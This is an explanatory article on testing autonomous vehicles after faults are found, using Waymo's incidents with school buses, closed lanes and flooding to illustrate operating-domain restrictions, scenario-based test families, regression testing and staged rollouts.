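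Some outside evidence supports a good average record. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Austin's school district recorded thousands of illegal passes of stopped school buses in one school year, and most involved human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But human drivers far outnumber Waymo's cars, so a fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

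A self-driving car can have a good average safety record and still have a serious fault in one kind of situation. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days amount to at most about one in 260,000 trips. The share of closed lanes that the cars entered would be more informative, but the published accounts do not include the number of closures they met. The failure rate would be 1 per cent if they met 1,100 closures and 0.01 per cent if they met 110,000. Crash statistics also leave out cases where a car speeds past road workers without hitting anyone. Waymo's comparison is relevant to whether its cars reduce injuries overall, but it is weak evidence of whether they can handle a closed lane.

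### Narrowing the operating domain during the repair

A team that has found a dangerous fault can keep its cars away from the conditions in which it occurs. For example, on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep on a road with a 40 mph limit, but it slowed down instead of stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed its approved operating conditions the same day, using weather-related controls and new maps to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

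Waymo did not do the same for school buses. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked the company not to offer rides while children were arriving at or leaving school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Waymo considered its updates sufficient and declined to suspend service. A pause limited to those hours would have meant giving up some rides, but Waymo's cars would have met fewer stopped buses while the repair was unproven.

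Restrictions can have gaps too. In May, after the limits for flooded roads were in place, Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. On 6 November it adjusted the operating conditions to keep cars away from closed freeway lanes, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. Excluding closures works only if the company or the car knows where they are, and that knowledge had already proved unreliable. Excluding all freeways, as Waymo did by 11 November, does not require it. Similarly, a ban on driving in heavy rain would prevent all the collisions of the late-braking planner in the cut-in example, but only if the car could tell heavy rain from light rain.

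Under new California rules, emergency officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A team should test how its cars, including any already inside the area, carry out such an order.

It also helps to decide in advance what evidence will end the restriction. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, a team needs to test them without a failure on 2,995 closures drawn at random from those the cars will meet. California has not published such a number.

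### Turning one incident into a family of tests

The team should first try to reproduce the incident in simulation with the old software. If the old version passes, the simulation lacks whatever caused the failure, and a pass with the new version is not evidence that the repair works.

Next, the team turns the incident into a logical scenario with ranges that extend beyond the reported cases. For the school bus, it might vary the following:

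| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Position of the bus | ahead in the same lane, oncoming, on a side road |
| Signals | lights only, lights and stop arm, stop arm hidden by another vehicle |
| Time the bus stays stopped | 10, 30, 60, 120 s |
| What waits behind the ego vehicle | nothing, a car, a city bus, an ambulance |
| Children | none, at the kerb, crossing, hidden behind the bus |
| Remote agent | not asked, right answer, wrong answer, no answer |

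These make 2,304 combinations, few enough to simulate them all. The hidden child is included partly because of another NHTSA investigation, into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in January 2026. Head Topics reports that the girl had climbed out of a car in a stopped line of traffic and suffered minor injuries.

The pass criterion needs as much thought as the parameters. No collision occurred in the school-bus events that Waymo reported, so the car would have passed a test that checks only for collisions in all of them. The car should fail if it moves before the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its arm. The right behaviour is less obvious when an ambulance is waiting behind the car, and the team has to decide what it is before running the tests.

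Some variations should replace the bus. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly for an officer who was directing traffic by hand. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view, the junction cleared, and the car drove on and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction. The software had not retained the stop command while the officer was hidden. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash, which led to recall 26E087.

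This fault differs from the one in the school-bus recall, but both cars had stopped for a valid signal and then moved off before it ended. A family built around the rule "stay stopped until the signal ends" would include buses, officers, level-crossing barriers and road workers' signs, each hidden for a few seconds in some tests.

The freeway incidents show why such breadth matters. In April the cars missed signs on closed ramps, and in May they drove between cones. In the autumn they entered lanes closed by cones or vehicles, and one tried to pass a moving police block that had no cones or signs. A set of tests limited to April's closed ramps would have missed the later failures. A wider set would vary the markings, whether the map shows the closure, how late the closure becomes visible, and whether another hazard pushes the car towards the closed lane.

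As with the cut-ins, the team should keep some of these variations out of the training data.

### Rerunning old tests after an update

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that used to work has broken. The school-bus fault is a good reason to rerun the complete closed-loop suite after any change to the forecaster, including tests of unchanged features. Better forecast scores can't replace these tests, because they don't measure how the planner and its priority rules react to a new forecast.

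Engineers must compare the two releases case by case. Suppose the old release fails 10 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 8. The total has improved, but the new release may have fixed seven failures and introduced five. Engineers should explain those five before the release goes out, particularly if they involve children or road workers. They should also examine scenarios that both releases pass but handle differently, such as one where the old version waits for 40 seconds and the new version for only 10. If the simulator includes random disturbances, engineers should use the same ones for both releases and run each scenario with a changed result several times.

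Updates to maps, remote-assistance procedures and operating limits need the same treatment. Waymo's June 2024 recall of 672 vehicles, listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), covered an outdated map as well as the software. For a stopped school bus, the test suite would have to include the question the car sends to the remote agent and what the car does if the answer conflicts with its own detection of the flashing lights.

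Even a complete test suite contains only situations that someone has thought of or recorded, so a cautious team first installs the update on a small part of the fleet. It then compares how often each kind of event occurs per encounter in the updated cars and in cars still running the old version. Waymo installed the school-bus repair in stages over 12 days. Before the repair, the fleet received 1.6 citations a week. At that rate, 12 days was long enough to notice if the update had made matters much worse, but showing a 90 per cent reduction would have taken about 18 school weeks without a citation.
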